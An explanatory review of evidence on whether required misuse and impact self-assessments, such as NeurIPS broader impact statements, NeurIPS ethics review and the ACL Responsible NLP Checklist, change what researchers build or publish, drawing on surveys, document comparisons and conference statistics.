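# Does requiring researchers to assess the misuse of their own work change what they build or publish?

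## What a required self-assessment is and how its effect can be measured

A required self-assessment is a written judgment of a project's risks that a funder, conference, university or government demands from the researchers doing the project. It is usually a condition of getting a grant, publishing or starting work. Some institutions ask a single question on an application form, and others want a paragraph in the finished paper, a checklist or a long report.

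Three British funders of biology and medicine were among the early adopters of required self-assessment. In September 2005 the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Wellcome Trust agreed to add a question about misuse to their application forms, according to Carr's *Managing Risks of Research Misuse*. AI research followed in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of broader impact. In *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that now includes BBSRC and MRC, announced a new question for its grant form from early 2026. Companies that train the most capable AI models also write assessments of their own systems. Whether these assessments change what people build or publish, and not just what they write about it, is an empirical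 question that is surprisingly hard to answer.

Self-assessment requirements are meant to make researchers think about harm and to alert their readers to dangers only a specialist would notice. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, add that the habit could in time lead researchers to choose different topics. A requirement may also deter some projects, since a team that cannot write a respectable answer may decide not to start. Nobody expected the requirements to do much to deter the misusers themselves. BioWorld reported that Colin Blakemore, then head of the MRC, conceded that the 2005 measures alone could not stop a committed terrorist.

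The worry is that researchers will fill in the form without changing their work. They have reasons to emphasize small risks and omit any that threaten the project or their employer, and a calmly written assessment may make readers overconfident. Prunkl and colleagues describe a pilot in which a British funder asked applicants in nanoscience for a register of risks. Most applicants wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews they said they felt "out of their depth", so lack of skill may explain these answers as much as self-interest does. Institutions have interests too. According to BioWorld, the British funders of 2005 hoped that self-regulation would spare them government regulation.

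### Self-assessment, institutional review and misuse

In institutional review, a body outside the project team judges a project's risks and has some say over whether or how the work goes ahead. The best-known example is the institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that reviews research on human subjects. Page and Nyeboer (2017), in *Improving the process of research ethics review*, describe such boards as independent evaluators who block research unless it meets the standards.

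In practice, self-assessment and outside review are often combined. Researchers who apply to an IRB must themselves describe the risks and propose concrete steps to make harm less likely or less severe. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) guides applicants to EU programmes, who must write a self-assessment if their proposal raises a listed issue. The self-assessment then becomes part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check or audit it later. If such an applicant decides to restrict access to a dataset, either writing the self-assessment or the prospect of an audit may have prompted the decision.

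Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of a result, tool or dataset by someone else. Work is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) gives the example of a team that looks for weaknesses in airport security. The team's findings help the airports but would also help anyone planning to attack them.

A hypothetical case shows how misuse differs from accidents, bias and wrongs to research participants. A university team gathers 50,000 photographs of faces from public web pages, labels them with names, and trains a system to recognise people in poor light. If a security service downloads the set to pick out demonstrators, that is misuse. If a badly configured server exposes the names, that is an accident. If the system makes more errors on darker skin, that is bias, and it will do harm even when the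 user means well. If the people in the photographs never agreed to take part, the team has wronged them whether or not anyone uses the data. These problems also need different remedies, because consent forms would not stop the security service and restricting access to the data would not lower the error rate.

In *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) similarly separate research integrity (fraud, reproducibility, honest reporting of limitations) from harms of the research process and from downstream consequences. They count errors, accidents and misuse all as downstream consequences. They also warn that a safeguard in one category can cause harm in another. For example, methods that protect the privacy of research subjects could enable research that is later used to invade other people's privacy.

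Most institutions nevertheless ask about misuse together with other kinds of harm. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service for conferences on language processing, has a single question on "potential risks" that covers malicious use, environmental impact, fairness, privacy and security. The checklist that NeurIPS (2021) introduced in place of its impact statements combined the same topics. At ACL Rolling Review, even "dual use" includes harm from technology that works as intended and harm from its wrong answers. Among biology funders, UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* also covers accidental release, and Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* covers unintentional as well as intentional misuse. There are good practical reasons to combine these risks, since a laboratory that guards a pathogen against theft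 also guards it against leaks. But combining them makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a count of papers that "changed after an ethics question" will include both papers whose teams deleted participants' names and papers whose teams withheld a dangerous tool.

### Three levels of effect

Suppose the face-recognition team has to answer a question about harm. It might give an opt-out, an answer such as "not applicable" that meets the requirement without assessing anything. If it does more, the effect can reach one of three levels.

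- A wording change alters what the paper or proposal says about harm and leaves the work as it was. The team adds a paragraph warning that governments could use the photographs for surveillance.
- A release change alters what the team publishes or shares, when, or with whom. The team gives the photographs only to laboratories that sign an agreement, or publishes its results and keeps the images.
- A research change alters the topic, data, methods or safeguards of the work, or ends it. The team switches to computer-generated faces, or drops the project.

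The European Commission advises applicants that they must explain the risk of misuse in the proposal, and that they may choose to publish only part of the results or to adjust the design, for instance by using dummy data.

Wording changes can help. A warning can alert a later researcher who would have missed the danger, and a narrower claim can keep a buyer from relying on a system that does not work. But the paragraph the face-recognition team added does not change how many people can download the photographs. A change to the release does, though how much depends on whether anyone vets the people who sign the agreement.

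Published studies do not always classify changes in the same way. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of papers and distinguishes rhetorical revisions from changes to procedures and changes to methods. Its "procedures" category includes consent and oversight as well as release and access, so a team that starts asking participants for consent can be counted with a team that restricts access to its data.

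### Four ways in which requirements differ

How much a required self-assessment can change what researchers build or publish depends on when they have to complete it, who reads it, what consequences it can have and whether the public can see it.

A grant applicant, who has collected no data yet, can change the method more easily than someone with a finished paper, who can mostly change only its wording and release. Prunkl and colleagues place IRBs and funders early in the research process, and NeurIPS and other computing conferences that check ethics late. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) suggest that authors write their statements early if the purpose is to help them decide whether to change direction. Nobody knows at that stage what the project will turn up, so UKRI expects researchers to review their risk assessments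 regularly, and grant holders must report any significant rise in the risk of misuse.

Specialists read some self-assessments, while others have no designated reader. UKRI tells its expert reviewers to consider whether risky work is justified and whether the applicants looked properly at alternatives. ACL Rolling Review gives the checklist to reviewers, who consider it as one of several factors in judging the whole paper. If no one reads an assessment, any effect must come from writing it.

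Required assessments differ in what puts a submission or grant at risk. At ACL Rolling Review, an author may answer "No" to a question without penalty if they justify the answer. The conference rejects submissions without review if they systematically omit both the relevant sections and the justifications, so a dangerous project with a complete form avoids this penalty. The EU goes further, because a proposal's reviewers can write specific obligations into the grant agreement, and a team that breaches them may lose part or all of the grant. UKRI can make an award depend on a formal risk assessment or on review by a local safety committee. High stakes make applicants more attentive to the assessment, but also give them a motive to understate the danger. UKRI tries to remove that motive by promising that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice the funding decision.

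Making self-assessments public also has benefits and drawbacks. In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged, but did not require, researchers to append their checklists to accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review removed that choice for language researchers with *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), which announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers from that conference onwards. Outsiders can then compare the answers with the paper. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they name certain risks publicly. Publication also affects what evidence is available, since outsiders can study a printed statement far more easily than a confidential grant application.

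### Why effects are hard to show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference starts requiring self-assessments and authors then restrict the release of 17 of the next 100 papers with some potential for misuse. Some of these authors would have held something back anyway, because a colleague objected or because habits in the field were shifting. If authors restrict the release of 12 of 100 similar papers without any requirement, the requirement's effect is 17 − 12 = 5 percentage points.

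With only 100 papers in each group, even the 5-point difference is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +15. A study of that size could not distinguish the requirement's effect from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, an investigator would need about 770 papers in each group. The difference may also include changes unrelated to misuse. If 3 of the 5 points come from teams that removed participants' names before sharing data, only the other 2 could reflect changes made to prevent misuse.

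Real cases usually lack a comparison figure like the 12, because an institution tends to impose a requirement on everyone on the same day. Last year's papers are a poor comparison because other things changed over the year, and another conference's papers come from different people. Random assignment would solve this, but it is rare. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 empirical studies of research ethics review and found no controlled trial among them, randomised or otherwise. There is a randomised trial of an author checklist in animal research, but it dealt with how scientists report experiments.

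Without a comparison group, investigators often ask people about the effect. Of the 198 studies, 92 used surveys. Of those, 63 surveyed ethics committee members, 28 surveyed researchers, and 4 surveyed research participants. Researchers who say that a form changed their plans may be right, but they know which answer makes them look good, and they may not remember what they intended before they saw the form.

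Comparing documents avoids the problem of relying on memory but has other problems. A difference between two versions of a paper does not show why the researchers made the change, as Nishi and colleagues note; the project may have moved on. The comparison also misses anything researchers did before the first version because they knew they would have to assess misuse, so it would miss deterrence.

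What can be measured also depends on which papers are public. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) draws its dataset of NeurIPS impact statements from accepted papers, so it omits those in rejected papers. According to Nishi and colleagues, ICLR is the only one of the three large machine-learning conferences that publishes all submissions and reviews; NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

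Abandoned projects are even harder to detect, because they leave no paper. If 4 of the 100 teams in the invented example read the question and gave up, an investigator would find 96 papers and record no abandonments, though dropping the work is the strongest response a team can make. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect of ethics review for this reason. Even a count of abandoned projects would not show the question's effect, because researchers drop work for many reasons. Nicholls and colleagues' review includes a few studies that followed projects over time. One of them found that researchers had abandoned 20% of the research that a British ethics committee approved between 1970 and 1978. Here too, an investigator would need the abandonment rate for similar projects that never faced the question.

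Institutional review is the natural comparison for self-assessment, but there is about as little evidence of its effects. Coleman and Bouësseau complained in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008) that regulators encourage committees to attend to form over substance, and that audits mostly examine structure and process. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that federal agencies inspect few of the roughly 2,300 American boards, with one agency aiming for three or four routine inspections a year. It also concluded that the two responsible federal bodies had not assessed whether the boards are effective, a finding that the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* quotes as a reason for new research. Even if self-assessment is found to change little, that would not yet show that outside review would change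 more.

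## The broader impact statement at NeurIPS 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a broader impact statement covering both the good and the harm their work might do. The rule lasted only a year in that form, but it applied to more than 9,000 submissions, and the accepted papers were published with their statements. Several teams have since studied the statements, the people who wrote them and the ethics review that NeurIPS introduced at the same time.

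### The 2018 proposal

The idea came from a 2018 proposal by members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *It's Time to Do Something*, a later copy of the proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider all "reasonable" impacts, good and bad, and support them with citations. One possible starting rule was that authors must address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

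They expected this to change what people built. For example, someone who invents a system for crowdwork, in which people do small online tasks for pay, would ideally design it not to encourage very low wages. Failing that, the inventor could name the laws or tools that might offset the harm.

Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish papers that would probably do more harm than good. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such work, however, because taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. Peers would penalize researchers for harmful work by considering their choice of projects in decisions about jobs, tenure and promotion. Hecht and colleagues also predicted that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

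*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) traces the NeurIPS rule to this proposal, but NeurIPS adopted only part of it. Authors had to write about harm, but their statements did not have to meet any quality standard, and the rule did not make researchers' careers depend on the projects they chose.

### What NeurIPS told authors

The call for papers, reproduced in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required a statement on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both positive and negative. The organisers wanted authors to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. Ashurst and colleagues report that official guidance was very limited, and the example NeurIPS offered was a paper with a 191-word statement.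 The section did not count towards the page limit, so authors could write a long statement without shortening the rest of the paper.

The paper template also let authors opt out by stating that the section was "not applicable". NeurIPS said this option was meant for work that was very theoretical, or so general that its authors foresaw no particular application.

The statement had little influence on whether a paper was accepted. Prunkl and colleagues explain that NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed impacts adequately, but would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. In the call for papers, NeurIPS separately reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. Researchers with harmless work therefore risked almost nothing by writing a careless statement, but a candid statement might have drawn attention to troubling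 work.

### What the statements contained

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 opt-outs, or about 10%. Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous, and the team classed 45 of those as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7% if none of the ambiguous statements had counted as opt-outs and 11% if all of them had.

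Opt-outs were much more common in abstract fields. About 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of theory papers therefore included a statement, even though NeurIPS had said they didn't need one.

Most statements were short, with a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest were two words, "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had contributed mainly this kind of analysis, so the team had probably planned to study misuse whether or not NeurIPS asked for it.

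Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement, and a fifth of the statements had no synonym of "negative". They call the method crude because an author can describe a harm without using any such word. The word counts also suggest that few authors wrote at length about misuse. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained the word "malicious".

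Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors left out negative consequences, some declared that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Authors rarely said who should prevent the harms they named.

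Authors spent little time on the statements, which may explain some of this. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. More than three quarters believed the statements played no part in decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

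Of all respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Some supporters of the rule said thinking about impact was the most valuable part. Others felt unqualified, or saw one more burden on overworked people, and one said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements. Respondents found the survey through email lists, chat channels and social media, so people with strong feelings about the rule may be overrepresented.

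These three studies are good evidence that the wording of papers changed. About 90% of accepted papers discussed impact in some way, whereas earlier papers in the field had almost never considered harm, according to Hecht and colleagues. But none of the studies followed a project both before and after its authors wrote the statement, so they cannot show whether anyone changed a method or held back a dataset. A large effect on the research seems unlikely, because authors spent only an hour or two writing the statement at the end of a project. The requirement could affect authors' choice of topics more slowly, but counting words or themes would not reveal that.

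### The ethics review of 13 papers

NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could raise an ethics flag, and the chairs sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the chairs' account of the results. Advisers assessed 13 papers, roughly one in 700 submissions. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to revise the impact section thoroughly to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly. Others had to change the submission itself, for example by removing problematic datasets.

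The NeurIPS 2020 call for papers allowed the chairs to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, and they rejected four on those grounds. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that such rejections were not possible. They may have meant the narrower promise that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement.

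So at most 11 papers are known to have faced consequences beyond wording, and fewer if we exclude those whose authors only had to rewrite their impact sections. All of these consequences came from institutional review, in which a technical reviewer raised the flag, outside advisers assessed the problem, and the chairs could refuse publication. The statement may still have helped in ways the chairs' figures do not show. A reviewer may have noticed a danger because the authors had described it, or authors may have cleaned up their data before submitting because they expected questions.

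The 11 papers also don't show that the review prevented misuse, since removing a dataset often protects the people whose data it contains rather than preventing misuse of the research. Researchers whose papers NeurIPS rejected could still submit them elsewhere.

### Why researchers seldom look for harms early

Hecht and colleagues assumed that researchers who had to write about harm would think about it while still choosing what to build. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this assumption by interviewing 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities, half of them doctoral students or postdocs and half professors. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and nine had released a system to the public. The interviews covered unintended consequences of every kind, not only misuse.

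All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none. They thought ahead about harm only when they had to write something, such as a grant application, an IRB application or an ethics statement for a conference. The conference statements prompted this thinking late. One student said they make researchers think about societal issues when they are writing, rather than "when they are designing studies".

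Lack of time was one reason. Universities reward publications, and several interviewees felt that stopping to think about harm would slow them down. The interviewees also had no method for thinking about harm. None used brainstorming tools, such as cards that prompt designers to imagine whom a product might harm. Many wanted guidelines or worked examples, as the respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey did.

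Many also believed that their work was unlikely to be misused or that someone else would catch the risks. Some thought that their good intentions made it safe. Others considered it too obscure to attract misuse, and one language researcher thought that anyone producing fake news at scale would choose a different model. Several relied on their IRB, although US rules exclude effects on society at large from these boards' reviews. Students expected their advisers to spot dangers, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

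The interviewees did change their research in response to actual problems. Eighteen of the 20 said their work had already had unintended consequences, and 13 described how this had affected their later decisions. Three had adjusted a current project, three had found a new direction, and three had ended a project or dropped an idea. One student changed topics after people on Reddit raised a problem the student hadn't considered. Another recalled an adviser rejecting an idea at the start of the student's doctorate because it could have "negative use cases". The 2018 proposal was meant to encourage this kind of change, which here came from a conversation with an adviser when the student had little to lose by dropping the idea.

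Twenty interviews cannot show how common such decisions are. Because people may exaggerate their concern when they talk to a researcher about ethics, the fact that none of them claimed to look for harms routinely is stronger evidence that they didn't.

### Arguments for and against the requirement

Prunkl and colleagues wrote in early 2021, when NeurIPS had required the statements only once and few data were available. Their main argument for the requirement was that researchers know their own methods best, so they can spot technical limits and possible applications early. New technology often spreads faster than governments can respond, so a warning at the research stage gives other people more time to prepare. Technical researchers could work on safeguards, officials could change policy, and the public could put pressure on companies. A large set of statements would also show where researchers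 agree about risks and where more discussion is needed.

Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers can understand a method without knowing how society will use it. Forecasting the effects of technology is hard even for social scientists who specialise in it, and most computer scientists have no training in it. Asking computer scientists to write about ethics may suggest that ethics is easy, since it would seem odd to ask ethicists to write about whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. A separate section can also make ethics look like an afterthought. For that reason, UKRI had dropped a compulsory impact section from its grant applications, preferring that applicants build impact into the project. A rule aimed at individual authors may also suggest that they can prevent harm alone, when prevention usually takes many people.

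The 2020 statements showed which risks authors commonly recognised, such as bias and privacy, and, by omission, which ones they neglected. But few authors can have produced the careful early warnings that Prunkl and colleagues hoped for, given how little time the survey respondents spent on their statements.

The disagreement is over whether better guidance and incentives would have fixed the statements, or whether asking authors for them at submission was a mistake from the start. Prunkl and colleagues leaned towards improving the statements through clearer instructions, access to ethics experts, prizes for good statements and a real role for the statements in peer review, though they weren't certain this would work. Ashurst and colleagues likewise thought that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what such a requirement could achieve. Better guidance would probably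 have produced better statements, but authors would still have written them after finishing the research.

In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar (2022) agreed with Prunkl and colleagues that the field should debate these measures publicly. The first of the article's three recommendations was more research on the measures' effects. By then, NeurIPS had already replaced the broader impact statement.

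### The checklist and the ethics review of 2021

In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. They had surveyed authors, who wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Its question on impact was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit by a page to make room for this and other new requirements. The question covered only what the paper said, so an author could truthfully answer "yes" after adding a paragraph and changing nothing else. In the accompanying guidelines, NeurIPS also encouraged authors to discuss mitigations.

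Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%, down from about 90% the year before. The team checked only 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 20%. Even with that many misses, the drop would be large. Much of the 2020 change in wording evidently depended on the requirement.

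The authors who still wrote about impact seldom did anything to reduce harm. Liu and colleagues coded a random sample of 231 discussions. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of them, often in connection with faked videos or surveillance, and discussed benefits in 36%, although the 2021 instructions concerned harms. They proposed a mitigation in only 26 (11%) and had carried one out in five. One of the five was a faster algorithm that reduced the environmental impact of training large models. The algorithm was part of what the paper proposed, so its authors may well have developed it for its speed and described it as a mitigation afterwards. Other authors left the problem to users, to future work or to their whole subfield, on the grounds that their paper added no new danger.

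NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who this time assessed flagged papers whether or not they had strong technical reviews. The chairs said the process was meant to be educational and that they did not want to police submissions.

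| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Compulsory | Optional |
| Accepted papers with a statement | About 90% | About 33% |
| Papers that ethics reviewers assessed | 13 | 250 |
| Acceptances with ethical conditions | 7 | 8 |
| Rejections on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

The review led to conditions or rejection for 11 papers in 2020, when every author had to write a statement, and for nine in 2021, when most authors wrote none. If reviewers had needed the statements to find problem papers, the number should have fallen further. The comparison is weak because the 2021 review covered many more papers and the chairs searched for problem cases themselves. Still, it fits the view that the conditions and rejections came mainly from the review and would have occurred without the statement.

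The single rejection in 2021 illustrates the problem of timing, because the chairs decided that the necessary mitigations were too difficult to complete before the final version was due. A reviewer who had raised the same concerns at the planning stage might have saved the project. The conditions placed on the eight other papers were easier to meet, and NeurIPS eventually accepted all eight.

The ethics reviewers asked for changes in wording to most flagged papers. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing something in 6%. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half, and asked for steps towards mitigation in 27%. A few suggestions concerned the research itself. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.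 Another objected to an image collection that its creators had withdrawn. The authors said they had used it only because an earlier paper had, and agreed to replace it.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews and accepted at least some suggestions whenever a review contained any. Bengio and colleagues report a response rate of only 31% across all the ethics reviews, including those that NeurIPS kept private. The public reviews overstate how cooperative authors were, because they belong mostly to accepted papers, whose authors had more reason to cooperate. A promise to revise is also weaker evidence than an actual revision, which Nishi and colleagues looked for at ICLR.

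Whether a paper received this scrutiny depended partly on luck. In an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for key terms and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some that used withdrawn datasets and others on surveillance or on generating faces and voices.

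The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Bengio and colleagues report percentages that imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw a problem in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. Outside review affected papers more than self-assessment did, but it did not reliably identify the dangerous ones.

### The current checklist

NeurIPS has kept both measures, and 128 people agreed to serve in its 2022 ethics review. Other conferences introduced their own requirements, and ACL Rolling Review based its checklist for language research largely on the NeurIPS one. In 2023, Olteanu and colleagues found that conferences devoted to responsible AI had not explicitly enforced anything similar, perhaps because researchers in that field tend to assume their work is beneficial.

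Authors still do not have to write a separate section, but NeurIPS (2025) tells them they should consider negative effects on society and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook links the checklist to a code of ethics that covers the research process and the work's wider effects on society and the environment.

The checklist has 16 questions, many of them on topics such as experiments, theoretical claims and limitations. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "n/a", so they can still opt out, as they could in 2020, but with a shorter answer. NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks a checklist. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors who are open about possible harm. This removes a reason to hide problems, but an author who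 admits to having ignored the question will usually face no penalty.

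## Author checklists in language research and a randomised trial in animal research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build systems that read and write human language, answer a checklist much like the one at NeurIPS. The published forms from EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences, show how authors respond when they know that anyone may read their answers. These forms have no comparison group, so the best causal evidence comes from animal research, where a journal sent a checklist to a randomly chosen half of its authors.

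### How the Responsible NLP Checklist works

The Responsible NLP Checklist has 23 questions in five groups. In the first group, which applies to every paper, authors state whether they described their work's limitations and whether they discussed its potential risks. The other groups cover datasets, code and models; computational experiments; human annotators and research participants; and the use of AI assistants. Each of these opens with a general question, such as "Did you run computational experiments?", and authors who answer "yes" then answer more detailed questions.

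Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". On detailed questions, according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), authors who answer "yes" must name the section of the paper that deals with the matter, and those who answer "no" must give a reason. Answering "not applicable" takes the least work because authors need not add anything.

A team that trains a model to guess people's age and home region from their posts would face the checklist question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" If the paper discusses how a government could use the model to identify anonymous critics, the team answers "yes" and points to that section. If it doesn't, the team can answer "no" and explain why, or answer "not applicable" without explaining. As with the NeurIPS question of 2021, adding a paragraph to the paper would be enough for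 a truthful "yes".

### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao collected 3,214 checklists with 73,922 answers. Of the checklists, 1,809 came from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track for papers that reviewers usually consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. The researchers used a language model to read the forms and found three errors when they checked 2,911 items by hand.

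In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing potential risks. Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about experiments and datasets. The question about risks combines misuse with other risks such as bias, so the 53% is not specific to misuse.

Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as "dismissing" the risks of their work, which overstates what the answers show. They report only 223 main-track "no" answers to this question, about 12% of the papers. Most of the others, some 40% of all main-track authors, therefore probably chose "not applicable" and didn't have to explain their answer.

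A "no" can also be an honest answer. A paper that makes a grammar checker slightly faster may raise no risk worth discussing, and ACL Rolling Review promises not to penalise authors who justify a "no". An author who admits skipping the subject also gives readers better information than one who answers "yes" and cites an irrelevant passage. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who said they had discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical shortcomings. They did not measure how common this was, so the share of papers that discussed risks may be lower than the 47% whose authors said so.

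Authors may have a reason to prefer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions that included an earlier reproducibility checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also do more of what the checklist covers, so the answers themselves may not have affected the decisions. But an author who has heard of the correlation may not want to risk answering "no".

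The reasons that authors gave for answering "no" were often thin. Of 2,074 reasons in the main track, 213 were empty and 721 had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao class both groups as inadequate, which gives a failure rate of 44.9%. They acknowledge that word count is a crude measure. It can pass a long reason that is worthless, and it would fail an eight-word reason that they quote as acceptable, from an author who had not discussed licences: "The artifacts are used with their original license."

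Leaving the reason blank is harder to defend. Authors did this most often on the question about risks, where 17.1% of those who answered "no" gave no reason, though that is only about 38 papers. On the question about AI assistants, 3.1% did.

Some authors also contradicted themselves, for example by stating that they had neither used nor created any datasets, code or models and then that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao report such contradictions in 6% of checklists in their abstract, but in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%) and 18.1% of those in Findings in their detailed results. The contradictions are probably a sign of haste, since an author gains nothing from them.

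Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject contradictory answers and blank justifications, and that reviewers look more closely at papers that do not discuss risks. The first two changes would make the forms more consistent and complete, but a hurried author could still enter a perfunctory reason. Closer review could do more, because someone outside the project would have to judge whether the authors had missed a danger.

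### Required sections and copied text

All 3,214 of these EMNLP papers had a limitations section, even though about half of the authors did not report discussing risks. The conference requires a separate limitations section in the paper itself, where any reader can easily see whether it is there, but it requires only an answer on the form about risks.

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, traced the effect of this rule at EMNLP and its sister conference ACL. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section. EMNLP introduced the rule in 2022, and the share rose to 97.8% there that year, 98.9% at ACL the following year and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers that the two conferences accepted under the rule, 45 had no identifiable discussion of limitations. Such a large and sudden change, starting at the conference that introduced the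 rule, is hard to attribute to anything else.

The effect on content is less clear. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to classify the statements in 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025. The average number of kinds of limitation per section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025, while the typical section stayed at about 140 or 150 words once the rule was in force. The share of sections that described the study's scope as narrow, for instance because it tested only small models, rose from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% by 2025. Large language models were spreading through the field over the same years, so the rule may not be the cause. The earlier sections are also a poor baseline, because there are fewer than 300 and their authors wrote them voluntarily.

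Authors often softened what they disclosed. When they followed a limitation with a different kind of remark, 40.2% of those remarks were about future work, whereas Thaeprasit and colleagues would expect 32.8% if the statements came in random order. Only 8.2% described something the authors had done about the problem. In 90 papers from 2025, the section named no limitations and contained only material such as plans for further research. The limitations that authors did disclose are also mostly weaknesses of a study, such as a small sample, rather than ways someone could abuse its results.

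Researchers can also copy the statements they are required to write. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined how computer scientists disclose their use of AI tools. They extracted 12,577 disclosures from 19,525 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and found one that appeared word for word in 95 submissions. In its three paragraphs, the authors state that a language model helped to polish the writing, that it had no part in the ideas or the experiments, and that they take full responsibility for the content.

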